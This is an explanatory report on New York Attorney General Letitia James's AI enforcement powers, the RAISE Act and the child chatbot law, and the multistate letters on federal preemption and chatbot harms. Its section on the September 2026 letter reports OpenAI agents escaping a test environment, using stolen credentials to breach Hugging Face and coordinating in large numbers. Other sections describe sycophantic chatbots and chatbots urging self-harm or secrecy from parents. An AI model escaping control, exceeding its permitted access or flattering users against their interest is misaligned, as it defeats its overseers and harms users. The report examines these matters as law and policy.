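# New York's Attorney General in multistate coalitions on AI: federal preemption and the conduct of AI companies

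## What New York's Attorney General can enforce, and what preemption would remove

Letitia James has been Attorney General of New York since 2019. Since the spring of 2025 she has acted on artificial intelligence largely alongside other states' attorneys general. Their coalitions have urged Congress not to block state AI laws and pressed AI companies over harm to users, especially children. In November 2026 James also created a standing team in her own office, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. A federal law that displaced New York's AI statutes would weaken her ability to act against AI companies.

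### General powers over companies

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. New Yorkers elect theirs to a four-year term, so the governor cannot dismiss James at will. Her office defends the state in court and can sue businesses on the public's behalf without waiting for an injured customer to come forward.

Many of those suits rest on two statutes that do not mention AI. Executive Law 63(12) covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in running a business. Courts treat conduct as fraudulent if it has a capacity or tendency to deceive, and the office does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A single practice that affects more than one person counts as "repeated." Because the law also covers illegality, the office can sue over repeated breaches of other state or federal statutes. A court can order the company to stop, to repay its customers and to give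 up its profits. James's civil fraud case against Donald Trump and his company relied on this law.

General Business Law 349 prohibits deceptive practices in any trade or business, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. For decades it covered only deception, so it was hard to use against a product that harmed people without misleading them. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, extended the statute to unfair and abusive conduct. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), a law firm digest, explains that only the Attorney General may sue on the new grounds, while private plaintiffs are still limited to deception. The act also ended a court-made rule that had confined the office to "consumer-oriented" conduct. James promoted the act as a tool against hidden fees, unfair billing and abusive lenders. But its definition of abuse includes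 a person's reasonable reliance on someone else to act in their interest, and a lawyer could argue that this describes a teenager confiding in a chatbot.

The office can subpoena documents or testimony before filing a lawsuit. It needs a factual basis for its inquiry and a reasonable link between the inquiry and the material it wants, which is a much lower standard than proof of wrongdoing. A company can ask a judge to narrow or quash the subpoena, and the office can ask a judge to enforce it if the company ignores it. Attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI.

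### The AI statutes

General fraud law mostly applies after harm has occurred, one case at a time. Since 2025, New York has added statutes that set requirements for AI companies in advance.

The earliest law covers AI companions, which simulate a sustained human relationship with the user. Operators must make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to suicidal ideation. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists this duty among those the new unit will help enforce. Operators must also refer users at risk to crisis services and remind users, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to the technology site AlgeriaTech. The Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a New York State Senate-backed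 suicide prevention fund within the Office of Mental Health.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, concerns harm on a far larger scale. Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website applies to "frontier models," defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people,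 or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Many near misses do not have to be reported. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), for example, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must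 report that even if nobody has been harmed.

The Attorney General shares the work with DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), an office within the Department of Financial Services that handles registration, receives incident reports and writes the detailed rules. DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, who became deputy director in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. DIGIT can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

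The larger penalties require a civil action by the Attorney General. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- fails to report an incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- breaks its own framework.

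The March amendment cut the penalty caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is now 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause excludes smaller frontier developers, even though they have the same 72-hour duty. The office would probably have to rely on Executive Law 63(12) and its ban on repeated illegality to act against them.

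The Attorney General also may not receive incident reports. They go to DIGIT, which must consider forwarding them to her but does not have to, and the state's freedom of information law does not cover them. James's office therefore needs its own sources, and in September it publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous or potentially illegal AI development.

### The child chatbot law

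Hochul signed the newest of the AI statutes on October 28, 2026. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with James's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). The enacted text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars companies from offering users under 18 twelve kinds of design feature. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship, flatter, encourage secrecy, promote self-harm or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not draw on personal matters the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

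The ban also covers any user whose age the company has not checked, so a company that wants to keep these features for adults has to verify that they are adults. A user's own claim to be over 18 is not enough. The law exempts customer-service bots and research or technical assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics, and it exempts systems that a business uses internally. Its definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include general-purpose assistants, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles the point.

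The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. She can also write regulations, including ones that ban more features. Part of the law borrows the test courts apply under Executive Law 63(12), under which an output is deceptive if it has a capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors."

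Only the Attorney General can sue under the final text. The January draft, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have let injured users seek punitive damages. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions but tightened the rule on flattery. The final text bans flattery outright, while the draft banned it only when it took priority over the user's safety.

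Sources disagree on when the law takes effect. The enacted text sets January 1, 2027, the date also given in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Three weeks later, James's office gave June 2027 when it announced the ASSET Unit. The most likely explanation is a side agreement. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following session, as happened with the RAISE Act, and they record the terms in an approval memo. Bot Mutiny noticed such a memo on the bill's page. January 1 remains the legal date until an amendment passes, but companies will probably plan around the June date because only James can enforce the law.

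### The ASSET Unit

James announced the unit on November 17, 2026. Its first job is to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com staff report, describes a wider focus on privacy, digital fraud and online safety. It lists other laws the office can use, including data security rules, a ban on the harmful distribution of intimate images (real or AI-generated) and a requirement that advertisers disclose AI stand-ins for human performers. The unit will also draft policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

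Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, which sits within that division and works closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology. At the time of the announcement, about six weeks before the RAISE Act took effect, the office was still hiring. It is too early to judge how much the unit can take on.

### What preemption would remove

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is known as preemption. How much authority New York would lose depends on the form of preemption Congress chooses.

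| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. | A federal act that bars states from regulating frontier models would displace the RAISE Act. |
| Implied preemption | Federal law displaces state law without an explicit statement, because the two conflict or because Congress has occupied the whole field. | If federal law required developers to keep safety incidents secret, New York could not enforce its 72-hour report. |
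| Moratorium | Congress bars states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. | A ten-year moratorium would leave the child chatbot law on the books but stop James from suing under it. |
| Floor preemption | A federal rule overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones standing. | A federal 15-day deadline for incident reports would override a state's 30-day deadline but not New York's 72 hours. |
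| Savings clause | A passage in a federal statute lists the state laws it does not displace. | A federal act could override state rules on frontier models but spare state laws on child safety. |

New York's AI-specific statutes are the most vulnerable to federal preemption. Executive Law 63(12) and General Business Law 349 apply to every business, and a federal act aimed only at AI laws would probably not preempt them. James could then still sue a company that advertised a chatbot as safe for children when it was not. She could no longer enforce the duties that do not depend on proving deception or unfairness, such as the requirements to report incidents and publish frameworks, and the ban on listed features. She could not enforce them through the "illegality" part of 63(12) either, since breaching a preempted statute is not illegal. An act covering any state law as applied to AI could preempt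 the general statutes too, so the effect of the 2025 and 2026 federal proposals on her office depends heavily on their exact terms.

The RAISE Act already allows DIGIT to designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then comply by following that standard and sending DIGIT copies of its reports.

A president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force has to persuade a judge. New York's statutes remain in force until a court or Congress acts. StateScoop therefore overstates the order's effect in saying that it bans states from enforcing their AI laws.

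### How a joint letter comes about

Attorneys general have no vote in Congress, and joint letters are one of their main ways of influencing it. Staff from one or more lead offices draft the letter, negotiate changes and recruit colleagues from other states, ideally from both parties. Offices that only sign accept a largely finished text. A press release describing James as "joining" a coalition is therefore evidence that she endorsed a position, but not necessarily that her staff wrote any of the letter.

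The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), whose members are the chief legal officers of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories, often circulates draft letters to its members and collects signatures, and it sends many of the finished letters. Offices can also organize a letter among themselves, which is easier when only one party's attorneys general are likely to sign.

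A multistate letter isn't legally binding, however many attorneys general sign it. Congress can ignore it, and a company that receives one has no new legal duty, because duties come from statutes, regulations and court orders. But a letter does put the company on notice, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later. Each signatory can also follow up with subpoenas and lawsuits under their own state's laws.

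## Letters to Congress on state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, attorneys general sent Congress or federal agencies at least eight joint letters and comments about state AI laws, or about child-safety bills that would affect those laws. James signed seven of the eight and led or co-led two. The early letters asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone. By September 2026, she was asking Congress to regulate AI, as long as the states kept their powers.

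| Date | Recipient | Subject | Signatories | New York's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | Congress | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | 40 | Signed |
| November 25, 2025 | Congress | Ban on state AI laws proposed for the defense bill | 36 | Co-led |
| December 17, 2025 | Federal Communications Commission | Preemption of state AI laws by the agency | 23 | Absent |
| February 10, 2026 | Congress | House and Senate versions of the Kids Online Safety Act | 40 | Signed |
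| May 26, 2026 | Congress | KIDS Act | 44 | Signed |
| July 31, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Proposed policy statement on AI accuracy | 20 or 21 | Signed |
| September 23, 2026 | Congress | Federal regulation of advanced AI | 26 | Led |
| November 4, 2026 | Congress | Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act | 45 | Signed |

### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making tools. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*, the draft did not appear to cover laws that treat AI and other systems alike. On that reading, James would have kept her general powers against fraud but could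 not have enforced New York's AI companion law, due to take effect that November.

Forty attorneys general, including James, wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. According to StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*, they called the measure "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms. They objected mainly that the bill would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 75 new AI measures in 26 states that year, and states had earlier passed laws on explicit deepfakes, deceptive campaign material and AI-driven spam calls.

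State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* lists 37 signatories, which matches the number of states that signed, excluding other jurisdictions.

The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The attorneys general had asked for this, though it is hard to say how much their letter contributed. *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), a Reuters report republished in Insurance Journal, noted that more than 140 civil rights and consumer groups had also written to Congress and that state lawmakers had objected. The letter's bipartisan signatures probably made it easier for Republican senators to vote against a measure that their House colleagues had passed.

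### The defense bill

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again within five months. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), House Republicans were reportedly considering in November 2025 whether to add one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. On November 18 President Trump complained online about "overregulation by the States" and called for "one Federal Standard." OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also called for national standards instead of fifty sets of state rules.

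James led the response with the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire (NAAG, 2025). The Utah and New Hampshire attorneys general were Republicans. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes the letter as a short follow-up to the May letter, with more attention to children. The attorneys general asked Congress to reject any moratorium and instead work with the states on federal regulation.

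The attorneys general also listed state laws that a broad ban could block, including protections for renters against algorithms that set rents and rules requiring companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They noted that most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

Sources describe the 36 signatories differently. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) gives 35 states and the District of Columbia, but NAAG's press release names 32 states, the District and three territories. NAAG's page for the letter lists Nebraska where the press release lists Nevada.

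Eleven of those 32 states had Republican attorneys general. Florida and Texas did not sign, but that did not mean they supported the ban. According to *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, from another law firm, Cohen Seglias, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly rejected the ban, and politicians of both parties in Texas spoke out on the issue.

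Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban. Cohen Seglias says Congress deleted language already in the bill, while Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* describes only a proposed provision that the final law left out. Congress had now declined twice in six months to block state AI laws, and the administration turned to its own powers.

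### The executive order, the White House framework and the FTC

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It set up the Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct, to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

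Six days later, 23 attorneys general filed a comment with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks. In September the FCC had published a notice about using its own powers to preempt state AI laws, and the signatories argued that it had no authority to do so. James did not sign, and New York is not among the 22 states and the District of Columbia on the list of signatories that Robinson+Cole published. She probably still opposed federal preemption, because she had led a letter against it only three weeks earlier. North Carolina and Utah, two of her partners on that letter, also signed the FCC comment.

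In a nonbinding legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

The FTC released its proposed statement for comment on July 1, after a 2-0 vote. The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving them, which the FTC Act forbids. In the FTC's view, a state law that forces a company to make such changes conflicts with the FTC Act and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict. The FTC cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example of a law that appears to coerce companies in this way. But Colorado had replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits against the act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's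 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

James responded to this proposal by signing the comment that the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) submitted on July 31. The opening paragraph names 21 attorneys general, all Democrats, but Minnesota's is missing from the signature pages.

The signatories agreed with the FTC that AI companies must be accountable for their promises to the public. They rejected the idea that a model's outputs are neutral until a state interferes, noting that developers shape outputs from the start through their choice of training data and later training, and that many block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. They argued that if a hiring tool automatically rejects older applicants, its developer does not deceive anyone by correcting it to comply with discrimination law. They also objected to the FTC's view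 that false outputs, or "hallucinations," do not in themselves break the law, arguing that developers may become able to prevent them. On preemption, they replied that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces a state law.

The comment's claim that no adjustment of this kind reduces a model's accuracy is too strong. Adjusting a lending model to narrow the gap between groups can make it worse at predicting which individuals will repay, depending on how the lender measures accuracy. This weakness matters less for New York than for Colorado. The FTC's theory poses little threat to New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish plans and report incidents but does not prescribe what their models should output.

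The FTC statement was still a proposal in late November 2026. It is the only one of the three federal moves that James is known to have answered formally. Executive orders and recommendations to Congress do not normally have a public comment period.

### The KIDS Act

In May 2026 James joined a letter opposing a federal child-safety bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757). The attorneys general of Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the letter. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act* reports 44 signatories, and James's office also includes the US Virgin Islands.

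They objected that the bill would broadly preempt state laws in several policy areas and let the federal government intervene in ways that could restrict state enforcement. They also thought its protections were too weak, with gaps on age checks and emerging technologies and no comprehensive duty of care (a general obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to protect young users from harm).

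The signatories preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which has provisions to preserve state enforcement. James had already backed the bill in February, when 40 attorneys general asked Congress to advance it and reject the House version, according to NAAG's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress to Advance the Senate* (2026).

These bills were mainly about social media, but a broad federal act could also have preempted New York's child chatbot bill before Hochul signed it. Meta had opposed KOSA for years but reportedly dropped its opposition early in 2026 as part of a deal that would also have preempted state AI regulation (Axios, *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety*, 2026).

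The letter did not stop the House from passing an online child-safety package by mid-July. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), a Daily Signal commentary on the package, argues that the dispute is really about preemption. Over the summer, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced a version of KOSA with a duty of care, which the House version lacks. The two chambers were still deadlocked in late August, which left state powers intact but gave children in states with weak laws no new federal protection.

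### The request for federal regulation

James led a letter dated September 23, 2026, which the coalition released the next day. The 26 signatories asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately.

The attorneys general based their case on a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their developers' control. On July 16 Hugging Face, an online library of open-source AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week OpenAI acknowledged that the attack was by its agents, which had left a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break in. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI knew what the agents could do and failed to monitor them adequately. They also accused the company of playing down the breach, because outside researchers later found that more than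 1,200 of its agents had been working together as early as May. According to the letter, Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese developer have since reported similar incidents.

The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal. They argued that this method leads models to take reckless measures to finish a task, and that the companies have little incentive to fix the problem quickly. OpenAI's responsibility for the breach is not in dispute, but no court has ruled on the claims about its monitoring.

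The fullest accounts of the demands are Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) and a newsletter report by Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*. The coalition asked for:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
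- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings;
- experienced safety leaders who can make decisions free of profit pressure;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- safeguards against anticompetitive behavior;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

The last demand would give James more power. She could keep enforcing the RAISE Act and also sue companies for breaking the new federal law.

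The 2025 letters asked Congress to leave preemption of state AI laws out of a bill. The November letter also invited cooperation on federal rules but did not say what they should contain. In September 2026, the attorneys general gave Congress an outline of such rules. Their concerns had also shifted from scams and chatbots to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They wrote that they were already using state law against AI developers but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters."

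Support was narrower than for the November 2025 letter, which Utah and New Hampshire had led with New York. Neither Utah nor New Hampshire signed this time, and Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican state attorney general who did. Other Republicans were also worried about the Hugging Face breach, and in August fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Drummond, had written directly to OpenAI. Republicans and Democrats seem to have disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger.

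The headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) undercounts the signatories. The article lists 24 states, including New York, along with the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November.

### The November 2026 letter

The newest letter returned to child safety. In August, Meta had agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a group of states that claimed it designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. The settlement also requires changes such as daily time limits for minors. On November 4, NAAG wrote on behalf of 45 attorneys general to ask congressional leaders to pass the Senate version of KOSA (Jeter, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (2026)). Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass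 Kids Online* (2026) lists James among the attorneys general who joined.

The signatories argued that a settlement binds only one company, while a statute would cover every social media and gaming platform. Big Island Now's *Hawai’i attorney general urges passage of federal Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) quotes their request for national standards that would still preserve "our ability to respond to emerging threats." The September letter had asked for much the same arrangement for advanced AI, with federal rules added to state ones, but 19 fewer attorneys general signed it. Republicans are evidently more willing to accept new federal rules for children's platforms than for AI developers.

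Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast, the leading House bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, is being rewritten to keep more protective state laws in force.

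## Warnings and a subpoena to AI companies

James also joined many other attorneys general in signing two letters to AI companies in 2025 about harm to chatbot users, and another in January 2026 about nonconsensual images. The letters were not legally binding. In June 2026, her office served OpenAI with a court-enforceable subpoena as part of a multistate investigation.

### The August 2025 letter on children

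On August 25, 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent AI companies a letter from 44 attorneys general about sexualized chatbot conversations with children. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the letter, and James signed it. The signatories came from 42 states and two territories, so *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025) slightly overstates the number of states in its headline.

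The letter has 13 addressees: the technology companies Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft; the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI; and the chatbot companies Character Technologies, Chai AI, Luka, Nomi AI and Replika. Luka makes the Replika companion app, so two of the 13 are arguably one business. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* omits Microsoft and Nomi AI from its list, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) omits Character Technologies.

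The attorneys general were reacting to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. According to the Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules were more than 200 pages long and told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior to accept. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

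Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and he acknowledged that Meta had enforced that policy inconsistently. The attorneys general also cited two lawsuits. One alleged that a chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other alleged that a chatbot suggested a teenager should kill his parents.

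The attorneys general argued that companies that benefit from children's use of their products have legal duties to those children as consumers. They wrote that conduct that would be illegal if a person did it is not excused when a machine does it. They admitted that governments had acted too slowly on social media, and closed by warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

The attorneys general did not list any safeguards or set a date for replies. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. The word "knowingly" also made the threat narrower than New York law, which lets James sue over deceptive business conduct without proving that the company intended to deceive.

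Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment and that its app was only for adults, with content filters and age checks at sign-up. Meta declined to comment, according to Arab News, but had recently introduced controls to stop its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance. OpenAI said it would add parental controls, including alerts to parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress.

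### The December 2025 letter on sycophantic and delusional outputs

A December 9 letter to the same 13 addressees was much more specific (Attorneys General, 2025). Forty-two attorneys general signed it, including James. Two Republicans and two Democrats, from Pennsylvania, West Virginia, New Jersey and Massachusetts, led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*.

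This letter covered adults as well as children. The attorneys general defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by flattering users, validating their doubts or fueling their anger. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which a chatbot presents itself as human. Read literally, this definition covers every factual mistake a chatbot makes.

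They wrote that recent reports had implicated chatbots in:

- the deaths of a New Jersey resident aged 76 and a Florida resident aged 35;
- a murder-suicide involving a Connecticut man, 56, and his mother, 83;
- the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California;
- incidents of domestic violence and poisoning, and hospitalizations for psychosis.

For these cases, the attorneys general relied mostly on news reports, along with a medical case study for the poisoning and a court order in a lawsuit against Character Technologies. These sources show that the people had used chatbots, sometimes intensively, but do not establish that a chatbot caused each death.

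The attorneys general relied heavily on one report for evidence of harm to children, a study of Character.AI accounts registered to children by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. Its examples included chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children, encouraged violence and told a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication how to hide it from their parents. Many of the attorneys general had received similar complaints at their offices, but the letter does not give a number.

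The attorneys general had firmer evidence for their account of the cause. AI companies train a model using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The attorneys general argued that giving these ratings too much weight rewards a model for agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. They cited research on sycophancy and OpenAI's May 2025 explanation of how an update had made its model too flattering.

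#### The laws and the demands

The attorneys general said they were "concerned" that the companies were breaking state laws that require them to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They wrote that some chatbot conversations might also be crimes, because many states make it illegal to encourage a crime, coerce someone into suicide or give mental health advice without a license. Their examples came from states such as Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Kentucky and Maryland. They cited no New York statute, although New York's AI companion law had taken effect a month earlier.

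The criminal laws are harder to apply than the consumer protection laws. Crimes such as coercing a suicide usually require a guilty state of mind, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company had one. A consumer protection case can focus on what the company told users and how it designed the product.

The letter contained 16 requests. The main ones were for companies to:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results;
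- recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous outputs;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type;
- separate safety decisions from revenue goals and make named executives responsible for safety;
- submit to independent audits, and let outside researchers publish findings without the company's approval;
- log incidents publicly, set response times and notify users who received potentially harmful outputs;
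- protect employees and contractors who raise concerns;
- stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or secrecy from parents on children's accounts.

Some of these measures would be difficult to carry out. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded. Notifying users would be an enormous task if "delusional" included every potentially harmful error. Other measures, such as a permanent warning or a named executive, would need little new technology.

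The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, and to meet with their offices. Companies were to reply to staff in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so they could answer without publishing anything.

The letter became public on December 10, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. The next day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said in his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) that he expected his colleagues to keep pressing the companies while defending the states' right to regulate them.

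### The January 2026 letter to xAI

James and 34 other attorneys general next sent a demand letter to xAI about its chatbot Grok, which was producing nonconsensual images that users shared on the social media platform X. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) dates the letter to January 26.

xAI had already changed Grok, but the attorneys general said the changes did not protect people sufficiently, especially women and children. They asked the company to explain how it would prevent Grok from making such images, remove existing ones and suspend the users responsible. Urban Mag's *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards* credits James with leading the group, while Caribbean Life simply names her alongside the other 34.

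### The subpoena to OpenAI

New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to the Reuters text in Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The fullest list of its subjects comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. The states wanted documents on:

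- advertising;
- user engagement and retention;
- consumer data and health data;
- activities related to minors and seniors;
- deep learning models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT;
- model sycophancy;
- company policies.

In the December letter, the attorneys general had already complained about sycophancy, harm to children and elderly people, and designs that manipulate users into staying longer. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI knew that flattery kept people using ChatGPT, and what it did about the risk. Advertising and health data are largely new subjects, so the investigation goes beyond the letter.

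Unlike the states' letters, the subpoena could legally require OpenAI to provide information, but it could not make the company change ChatGPT. The states would need an agreement with OpenAI or a court order to do that.

| Step | What it can compel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint letter | Nothing | The December 2025 request for 16 safeguards |
| Subpoena | Documents or testimony, if a court upholds the demand | New York's demand to OpenAI in June 2026 |
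| Lawsuit | Evidence during the case; changes to a product, repayment or penalties if the state wins | Florida's case against OpenAI, also from June 2026 |

An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that the company took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to its existing protections, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, including a system that predicts users' ages, tools for parents, a ban on advertising aimed at children and safeguards that direct people in difficulty to outside help. The company did not say when it had introduced the safeguards or explain how they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys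 general* (2026).

#### How many states are involved

Reports differ on the size of the coalition. The Next Web and *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) both give 42 attorneys general. Condon refers only to "several states," and none of the dozen attorneys general he contacted had responded. OpenAI declined to identify the states.

The figure of 42 is unconfirmed and may come from confusion with the December letter, which also had 42 signatories. Those were 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, so "42 states" would be wrong for that letter too.

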